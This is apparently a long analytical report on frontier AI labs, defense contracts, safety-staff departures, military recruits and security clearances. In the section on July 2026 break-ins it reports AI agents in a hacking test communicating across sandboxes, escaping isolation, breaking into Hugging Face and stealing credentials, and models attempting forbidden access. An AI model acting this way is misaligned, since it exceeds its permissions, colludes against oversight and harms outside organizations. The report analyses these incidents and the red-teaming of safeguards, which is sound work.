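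| Lost trust in the company's approach to safety or its mission | William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Richard Ngo (OpenAI, 2024) | 4 |
| Could achieve more from outside | Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell (OpenAI, 2024) | 2 |
| Personal values or a change of direction | Lilian Weng (OpenAI, 2024) and Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, 2026) | 2 |
| Military work | Alex Turner (Google DeepMind, 2026) | 1 |

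Only one of the nine named military work. Adding the researchers who quit AI companies in the autumn of 2026 over fears of losing control of AI would probably lower that share.

But the share is misleading, because most of these people had no such contract to object to. Seven of the nine left OpenAI in 2024, more than a year before it accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses that January, but none of the seven is known to have given this as a reason for leaving. That is some evidence that a policy change alone doesn't drive safety staff away. Turner is the only one who left a lab that had already signed a contract with "any lawful use" terms, and he left because of it, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

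The OpenAI departures are useful mainly as a baseline. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. If he was right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these staff without a classified contract, over disputes about computing power, trust and the priority of new products. No departures on that scale have become public at DeepMind since April 2026. Military contracts would have to become much more divisive to drive out as many safety researchers as a lab's ordinary decisions about safety already have.

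Weng's later career is a small piece of evidence against the departure claim. She led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI, about five months after its Pentagon agreement, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. The agreement evidently didn't deter her, though her new job is not obviously a safety job.

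### Who stays silent

Public statements come only from people who are free to make them and want to. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements, which freed other former employees to talk. Some of Google's British contracts included a lifetime ban on criticism, which the company enforced against leavers until the end of October 2026.

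The rules therefore loosened at different times. By the autumn of 2024, people leaving OpenAI could criticize its safety culture with little to fear, and several did, but London staff who left DeepMind over the Pentagon contract before November 2026 still had reason to keep quiet. There are so few cases that a small undercount would change the result. If two more safety researchers had quietly left Google over the contract, the share who objected to military work would be 27% instead of 11%.

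Other biases work in the opposite direction. Journalists were looking for resignations over the Pentagon in 2026, and a researcher who left for a better-paid job had no reason to write an essay about it. Someone with several motives may also give only the most honorable one in public. These biases would exaggerate the role of principle in general, including worries about loss of control as well as objections to defense work.

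Zeki's data and SignalFire's retention rates also leave out anyone who turned down a job. If the contract put off some safety candidates or attracted others, DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures would change too little to notice among thousands of other researchers and engineers.

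## Recruits with military and intelligence backgrounds

The hiring figures for Google DeepMind and its rivals don't show how many recruits came from the military or intelligence agencies, so any claim about recruiting them has to rest on individual cases. Most of the best-known recruits joined boards or advisory bodies, or work on government business. The clearest improvement in a lab's safeguards came from nuclear weapons experts who kept their government jobs rather than joining the lab.

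### The argument for hiring them

Anne Neuberger became the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that revealed how the agency collects communications. In *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, she wrote that frontier labs lack an understanding of classified threat intelligence and of military principles such as proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A recruit from the NSA or the armed forces could supply some of that knowledge.

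Such recruits could also bring useful habits. Most software engineers work on systems that fail by accident, while intelligence officers work against people who search for a weakness the defenders missed, change tactics when caught, and bribe an insider if the software holds. Labs face such people because a thief who copies a trained model gets the result of an enormous investment. They may also face a model that hides what it is doing, and an engineer used to accidental failures could assume its good behavior is genuine. People who have handled nuclear weapons could not release something and fix it later, as software companies often do, because one failure could be catastrophic.

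Neuberger wanted a lasting partnership in which labs explain to the military what AI can and can't do, but she did not say that labs should hire people like her. She also wrote that the government lacks the labs' knowledge of how AI fails, and gave the example of sycophancy, where a model shifts its answers to please the user. A recruit from the NSA would have to learn about such failures after arriving. Her argument also doesn't require a lab to sell to the military first.

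### Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's safety committee

General Paul Nakasone led the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's force for attacking and defending computer networks, until early 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2024) said his first priority would be its Safety and Security Committee. The company emphasized protecting its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model.

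The board had formed the committee only weeks earlier, the same month Jan Leike resigned over safety culture. The committee already included OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, and the company planned to consult Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, according to Carrier Management (2024).

The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security practices. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) reports that the company was dividing up internal information so that fewer employees could see each part, adding staff to its round-the-clock security team, and considering a center where AI companies could share intelligence about threats. Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, might well recommend all of these measures, but so might Knight or Joyce. The review also led OpenAI to make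 the committee independent of management. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became chair of the four-member committee, which included Nakasone.

The committee can delay a release until OpenAI deals with a safety concern. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so. But he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models "in many other times as well," according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He added that the company had not pushed back.

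These delays are the best evidence that a committee with a security veteran on it changed a lab's decisions. But the reasons for them are not public, so they could have been due to Nakasone, Kolter or the staff who briefed them.

Roytburg (2024) reported that Snowden responded to Nakasone's appointment by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. Safety researchers who distrust intelligence agencies may have drawn a similar conclusion, though none of the seven safety and policy staff who left OpenAI that year is known to have cited the appointment.

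In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nakasone criticized the decision, despite his military background and Anthropic's competition with OpenAI. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes him as saying "We need Anthropic" and calling the designation "just not right." As a retired general, he can make this criticism to the Pentagon with more authority than a software engineer can.

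Nakasone's views on surveillance were more conventional. He said that surveillance powers must comply with the Constitution, the law on foreign intelligence and presidential orders, and that the public has to trust agencies to follow the rules. Dario Amodei had objected that the rules allowed too much. Nakasone would probably be a strong ally against an unlawful request, but less help against a use that is lawful but dangerous. It is unclear whether his committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose.

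### Richard Fontaine and Anthropic's trust

In June 2025 Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they can weigh its public mission against profit. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published Neuberger's essay. Anthropic listed his earlier posts at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

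No public decision by Anthropic can be traced to Fontaine. His close ties to the defense establishment did not prevent the company from refusing the Pentagon's terms about eight months after he joined as a trustee. He may have supported the refusal, opposed it or had no say, since trustees don't negotiate contracts.

Neuberger's essay appeared about three weeks after the refusal. She wrote that asking whether a use is lawful is never enough and that officials should ask "Is it wise?", but she thought Anthropic had "overreached" by seeking limits beyond the law. Think tanks publish many opinions, so Fontaine may not share hers. Still, people from the security establishment may bring its view of what a company should accept along with its caution about spies, and a lab cannot easily hire for one without getting the other.

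Fontaine also sits on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. According to Anthropic, the council's first members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator who served on the intelligence committee. Such a council can help a company understand government customers, but its members do not test models.

### Nuclear experts who kept their government jobs

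The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Anthropic said the original purpose was to find out whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the purpose as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. If Axios is right, a safety tool used by ordinary customers grew partly out of an effort to bring Claude into secret government work, which is what we would expect if the recruitment claim is true.

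NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment to see what information they could get from it. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that sharing it would not disclose more sensitive secrets. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

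Testing was awkward because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore invented test prompts using examples from the NNSA and asked the agency to check whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

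These figures make it possible to estimate the mix of prompts. If p is the harmful share of the test set, the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × p = 1 − 0.962

and p is about 0.73. A set of 300 would therefore have contained roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

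Even a much lower rate of false flags would matter in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of every million conversations are about building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

Anthropic had a mild version of this problem when it applied the classifier to a share of Claude's traffic. After events in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

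NNSA's experts knew which questions a weapons builder would ask, and Anthropic's staff knew how to turn that knowledge into a filter and handle its errors. Neither group could have done the work alone, but nobody had to change employers to do it. The collaboration depended on good relations with the government, though. President Trump's February 2026 order to drop Anthropic covered all federal systems, and it is unclear what happened to the nuclear work.

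Civilian agencies have provided similar help. Anthropic gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks, and at critical stages it was in daily contact with them. A lab can therefore get outside experts to attack its safeguards without a defense contract, although civilian testers may not have the NNSA's knowledge of warheads.

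### Whether contracts brought these people in

If defense contracts cause labs to hire security-minded staff, the hires should mostly come after the contracts. The dates of four prominent appointments don't fit that pattern well.

| | Position | Joined | The company's defense work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI's board and safety committee | June 2024 | Had dropped its ban on military uses, but won no Pentagon contract until a year later |
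| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | June 2025 | Already supplied national security customers; won its $200 million Pentagon contract a month later |
| James Baker | Strategist-in-residence at Anthropic | May 2026 | The Pentagon had excluded the company |
| Dan Driscoll | Senior counselor at OpenAI | November 2026 | Eight months into its classified agreement |

Nakasone joined before OpenAI had a Pentagon contract, so the contract cannot have caused his appointment, although directors may have expected him to help win one. Improvements in AI models probably also contributed to both the contract and the appointment, since the military had more reason to buy better models and foreign spies had more reason to steal them.

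James Baker spent ten years running the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. He joined Anthropic midway through the six months in which the government was removing the company's products, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms evidently didn't deter him. He analyzes how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, which is strategy work rather than model safety research.

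Driscoll fits the recruitment claim better. He resigned as Army secretary after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reported that OpenAI created a new post for him. He advises its leaders on how AI can strengthen national security and helps teams understand what security agencies need. He said he wanted to put the technology to work "responsibly," but his job is mainly to help people adopt it.

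Joseph Larson, who heads OpenAI's government business, is a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve and once oversaw Project Maven. He previously worked for the weapons maker Anduril, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board*. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who joined Anthropic, urged labs and the Pentagon at the Aspen Security Forum to think harder about how AI agents might be used "in a war fighting context."

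Defense contracts probably bring in people with military backgrounds, but largely to win and carry out more contracts. Some of them may warn colleagues about how soldiers could misuse a model. However, someone whose success depends on satisfying the Pentagon has less reason to press for a delay than someone on a safety committee, even if both have military experience.

### Security staffing after the break-ins of July 2026

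In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills by running them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

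OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. In May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI fixed the server and resumed testing three days later. Its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

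By then, Nakasone had been on the safety committee for two years. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. As a former head of Cyber Command, Nakasone would presumably have recognized intruders who regained access after being locked out, but only if he had seen the reports.

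Security work expanded after the break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, moved about 150 engineers to security work. That is nearly four times the number of technical safety researchers that a rough count, probably too low, found there in 2025.

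Anthropic's transfer of 150 people to security work fits poorly with the recruitment claim. They already worked at the company, a serious accident prompted the move, and the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic at the time. The transfer put far more people on security than all the known appointments from the military and intelligence agencies combined. The two groups are not equivalent, though, because engineers who move from product work have to learn how attackers think, and a few experienced recruits could make the other 150 people much more effective.

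OpenAI's response also needed people who understand models. Network controls can contain an agent that tries to break out, but they don't make it less likely to try. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests modeled on the incident, while its successor, Astra, never did. The company attributed the improvement partly to changes in training. The tests were OpenAI's own, and judging whether Astra would behave as well outside them is a job for alignment researchers.

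### Whether security skill becomes safety culture

A lab with excellent security staff could still have a poor safety culture if managers ignored what those staff reported. Research on the military gives some idea of the habits these recruits might bring.

*Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) analyzed the language of official documents from the Pentagon and large software companies. It compared five types of culture: hierarchy (rules and clear authority), adhocracy (flexibility and invention), market (competition and results), clan (loyalty and teamwork) and sense of duty. The Pentagon and the companies differed most on sense of duty. They also differed widely on hierarchy, and the Pentagon was much more hierarchical. They were most alike on clan culture.

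Recruits from the Pentagon would therefore probably bring a sense of duty and respect for hierarchy to a lab. Duty to the public could make someone insist on reporting a hazard, but duty to the organization could make the same person keep quiet. Respect for hierarchy could help a lab carry out a decision to stop work, but it could also discourage a junior researcher from asking for one. However, official documents describe the culture that leaders want, which may differ from how people behave, and habits vary widely among the Pentagon's millions of employees.

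Some parts of the American military are known for avoiding accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few disasters. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on aircraft carriers. When the pace picks up, authority on the flight deck shifts to whoever has the relevant expertise. Even the lowest-ranking sailor must halt operations if they see a danger, without asking permission. At OpenAI in June 2026, the people who had linked the suspicious activity to the test advised that the test could continue.

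The nuclear navy has an even stronger reputation. Its reactor program, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded, controls reactors from design to disposal. The director serves an eight-year term, and the fleet's commanders cannot overrule the program on reactor safety to keep to a schedule. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators cited the program as a model for NASA. They praised its leaders for seeking out bad news and minority opinions, and for examining a decision more critically when nobody disagreed.

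A lab that recruited from the nuclear navy would gain people who had seen a strong safety culture work, but they could not bring its structure with them. The navy's engineers can stop a ship because the navy gave them that power, and they have technical staff to support their judgment. OpenAI's safety committee can also delay a release, but its members are part-time. Many of the navy's procedures also depend on knowing what normal operation looks like. Reactor engineers work with physics they understand well and designs that last for decades, while a lab may release several models a year and can't fully explain how any of them works.

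The military's record is also less reassuring when outsiders examine it closely. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan investigated near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that the absence of a catastrophe had made the system look safer than it was. Strong discipline and loyalty could lead people to hide hazards to protect their organization's reputation. Reports tended to blame individual operators or omit incidents, and secrecy kept outside experts from checking and other units from learning.

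Sagan also showed how a precaution can create a new danger. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar's signal failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the base or a cable had broken. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at once, and could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

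Voss and Ryseff's results suggest that misplaced loyalty is a risk among a lab's existing staff as well as its recruits. Labs and the Pentagon already resemble each other most in clan culture, which rewards loyalty to colleagues. If a lab added military secrecy to that culture, its staff could end up both reluctant to report a hazard and forbidden to discuss it. Google closed internal forums after 2018, which shows that a company can lose some of its openness without hiring anyone from the military.

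### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, which Leike helped to lead. He had trained as an economist and had no military background. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the previous year arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important research. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members.

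He said managers were angry that he had gone to the board, and that the personnel department gave him a warning and told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo.

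An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims. She said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, but no independent investigation has settled why he lost his job.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him for reporting a hazard to its board. If that is true, hiring a general would not by itself have prevented it. OpenAI says it dismissed him for breaking confidentiality, a rule that a recruit from the NSA would probably enforce more strictly. Stricter secrecy would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for safety researchers to send unfinished work to outsiders who can spot its mistakes, which their research often depends on.

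OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment about two months after it dismissed Aschenbrenner, and cited protecting model weights as one of its concerns. Its directors may have agreed with Aschenbrenner's diagnosis. They may also have already been looking for a security expert, since finding a director usually takes months.

### Which safety tasks such recruits can do

Most of a lab's safety tasks need a mix of security experience and other skills, and the mix varies widely.

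| Task | What recruits from the military or intelligence can contribute | What else the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping thieves from copying a model | A great deal, especially knowledge of how foreign agencies work | Engineers who know the lab's own computing systems |
| Detecting spies among staff | Experience of investigations | Rules that prevent managers from using investigations against critics |
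| Stopping users from designing weapons | Specialists can recognize dangerous questions; most other veterans cannot | Engineers to build filters and limit false alarms |
| Containing an agent that tries to escape | Isolation, monitoring and quick response to intrusions | Researchers who can predict what the agent might try |
| Judging whether a model is deceiving its testers | Suspicion of convenient results | Alignment researchers who can study the model's reasoning |
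| Preventing harm to users' mental health | Very little | Psychologists, clinicians and product designers |
| Deciding whether to delay a release | Experience of weighing rare disasters | Independence, staff and the power to say no |

Kolter made a similar point when he listed the committee's concerns for O'Brien. Some, such as protecting model weights, resemble ordinary security. Others, including how far a model could help someone design a biological weapon and how chatbots affect people's minds, have "no real analogues in traditional security." The biological weapon example shows that military experience varies. Nakasone's career in network defense would not have taught him to recognize a dangerous question about physics or biology, and NNSA's weapons experts may know little about networks.

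In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human judgments. He had also evaluated advanced models for national security risks at CAISI, a civilian agency, so he had less to learn about how models fail than a recruit from Cyber Command would. Labs looking for people who understand both national security and AI safety may find more of them in agencies like CAISI than in the armed forces.

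## Security clearances and a government-led AI project

Few alignment researchers have a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, but recruits from the military and intelligence agencies often do. Only cleared staff may see how a lab's models behave on classified networks, and in the United States a clearance generally requires citizenship. This requirement applies regardless of a researcher's views on defense work, so it can exclude a Canadian who strongly supports a Pentagon contract.

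### Who can get a clearance

Executive Order 12968, which the Federal Register (1995) published, reserves clearances for US citizens whose history shows loyalty, honesty and sound judgment. Officials must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security." Researchers can't apply on their own. The contractor rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require several steps:

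1. A government agency or an already cleared company sponsors the lab, which needs its own approval before any of its staff can see secrets.
2. The lab decides which employees need classified information for a particular contract and submits their names.
3. The government investigates each person and makes a decision.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, and even then may see only what the work requires.

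A lab can't get security clearances for its whole safety team in case it needs them later. It must keep clearance requests to the minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees."

Non-citizens can't hold a clearance, but officials can give a few of them a "limited access authorization." This is allowed only when a contract urgently requires the person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret, and ends with the project, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors' staff. The authorization doesn't cover intelligence information, nuclear weapons data or anything the United States would not release to the person's own government.

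A leading expert on deceptive models might well meet the requirement for unusual skills. Officials could then let a Canadian expert check a Secret logistics system, but not a model that analyzes intelligence. DCSA also prohibits companies from assigning foreign nationals outside the United States to programs that involve access to classified information. A British researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would therefore probably have to move to the United States to do the work.

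Agency heads can already make exceptions to the executive order's limits on non-citizens when this serves "substantial national security interests," and a president could rewrite the order.

### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the latest average waits for contractors' staff in 2026.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the application | 21 days | 20 days |
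| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Older figures from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* show shorter waits across the government in late 2025, at 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, but they cover only the fastest 90% of cases. Researchers who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives probably fall into the slowest tenth more often than most applicants, so the average for all cases is a better guide for a lab.

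With an average wait, a Google researcher who applied for Top Secret clearance on April 27, 2026, the day the company signed its classified contract, would have received it around December 26. By then Google might have replaced the model the researcher was supposed to check.

The government can grant American citizens, but not non-citizens, temporary access for up to a year while it finishes the investigation, so citizens can often start sooner. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, about 80% of workers undergoing vetting can begin before a final decision. That estimate covers many kinds of government jobs, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

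The quickest option for a lab is to hire someone who already has a clearance. The same council reported that DCSA takes up to two days to approve a vetted worker's move to a new organization within the Pentagon's system. The difference between two days and eight months gives a lab with a new classified contract a strong reason to recruit from the military and its contractors, whether or not those recruits know much about how models fail.

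### How many researchers the rule excludes

No frontier lab appears to publish its researchers' nationalities, and no source seems to give a figure for safety researchers. Indirect evidence suggests that the citizenship rule excludes a large share of AI researchers in general. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate how many would be ineligible. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits to Meta's new superintelligence team, all of them immigrants.

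Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of OpenAI's employees, including some Chinese nationals, were not US citizens. She also said Americans made up only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026). She was arguing for a fast track to citizenship for noncitizen AI workers, so she had reason to emphasize how much the industry depends on them.

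DeepMind is in an even harder position because much of its staff, including many of its safety researchers, works in London, and most of them are presumably not American. A US government contract could therefore leave many of the lab's safety researchers unable to work on classified projects, even if none of them resigned.

Suspicion of foreign staff can also affect people who do no classified work. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He was a permanent resident, and prosecutors have not charged him with spying for a government, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* and Infobae. Some of his former colleagues discussed whether the Trump administration might press OpenAI not to hire foreigners.

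Two weeks earlier, senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. It would not ban foreign employees, and it has not become law. But a Chinese alignment researcher choosing between jobs might avoid a defense supplier for fear of losing the job later, even with no objection to its customers. Avoiding suppliers might not help, though. The Pentagon's Emil Michael cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one concern behind the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

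### A safety team that can see only part of the work

OpenAI promised to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" and said that cleared engineers would help the government use its models. It gave no names or numbers, and it didn't explain whether the researchers would read records of how soldiers used the models, approve new uses or only answer questions. The wording of the promise would allow either a handful of researchers who review problems when an officer reports them or a permanent team with access to everything.

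A lab could easily run short of cleared researchers with a particular skill. Suppose half of its safety researchers are citizens, and four of the researchers know how to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. If citizenship is unrelated to specialty, the chance that at most one of the four could get a clearance is about 31%. If a fifth of the citizens also refuse classified work on principle, the chance that at most one is both eligible and willing rises to about 48%. Objections that would barely affect a large team can therefore leave a small cleared team without a necessary skill.

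If one of the four does get a clearance and sees the model behave strangely on a secret network, she can't describe the incident to the other three. She could try to reproduce the fault with invented, unclassified material and share it with them, much as government nuclear experts helped Anthropic build a filter without handing over weapons secrets. This would work best if the fault lay in the model itself. If it appeared only when the model handled real intelligence reports, she might have to fix it alone, and no outside specialist could tell whether she had succeeded.

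A safety researcher on a government-led AI project would depend on the government for her access to classified information. Under the executive order governing that access, an applicant who fails the vetting can ask for reasons and request a review, but an official's decision that someone no longer needs access is "conclusive." An agency could therefore remove a researcher whose advice was unwelcome without questioning her loyalty. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has done this to AI staff. The best-known case of someone losing access after giving unwelcome advice is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, and its case against him included his opposition to a rapid hydrogen bomb program. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

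A researcher with a security clearance could say less in public after resigning than other researchers can. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers who it said had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were lead authors of a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. The three published their own account of the dismissals. If the dispute had concerned classified information, publishing the details could have been a crime.

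Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting his own bill for mandatory reviews, but anyone who leaves a lab hoping to check its military models from outside does face the clearance barrier.

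### Proposals for a national project

A government-led project to build advanced AI could require security clearances for everyone who develops a model, including those who now do all their work on unclassified systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's weak security, made the best-known case for such a project in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs would more or less voluntarily join forces, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He also wanted strict vetting, tight limits on which information each person could see, and much less freedom for staff to leave.

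Aschenbrenner's argument for a government-led AI project should appeal to some safety researchers. He thought private labs could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that a country with a secure lead could slow down and solve safety problems before going further. But he wrote far more about security and competition with China than about whether researchers would accept the conditions of working on such a project. Someone who joined to make the models safer could find it hard to quit if the project's leaders stopped listening to them.

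In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, along with priority access to supplies. The recommendation contained no plan for recruiting safety researchers.

An earlier proposal, made by the economist Samuel Hammond in Politico in 2023, put safety first. His "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" would bring the leading labs together, draw on their staff and study dangerous models in secure government data centers. A researcher who feared an AI race might have fewer misgivings about joining Hammond's project than the commission's, even if both required the same clearance.

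Critics have mostly attacked the race itself. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and concentrated power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, objected in 2024 that merging Western efforts into one project would remove rivals that now limit each other's power. A safety researcher who accepted these arguments would have good reason to turn down a job on the project, though the arguments aren't about hiring. A supporter could answer that the race will happen anyway, so careful people should work on the project.

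Demis Hassabis has favored international collaboration modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That would suit a workforce from many countries better, though its members would have to trust one another with technology that their governments see as a military advantage.

### What the US government had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the government had announced no project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. The closest in name was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It uses AI and the Energy Department's data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, not to build artificial general intelligence.

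The US government has instead sought earlier access to the companies' models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Safety researchers without clearances may therefore be unable to see the tests that apply to a model they helped build.

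On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, but it won't operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In November Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models to the National Security Agency before release. If it passed, the government would need many more people with security clearances who understand how models fail, and would have to compete with the labs for them.

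### The Manhattan Project as a test

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, recruited many of the world's best physicists into secret military work without requiring American citizenship. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. A British mission later brought more foreigners to Los Alamos, including Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had declined British citizenship. Today's citizenship rule would have excluded both men unless officials made an exception, and the limited access available to non-citizens would not have covered nuclear weapons data.

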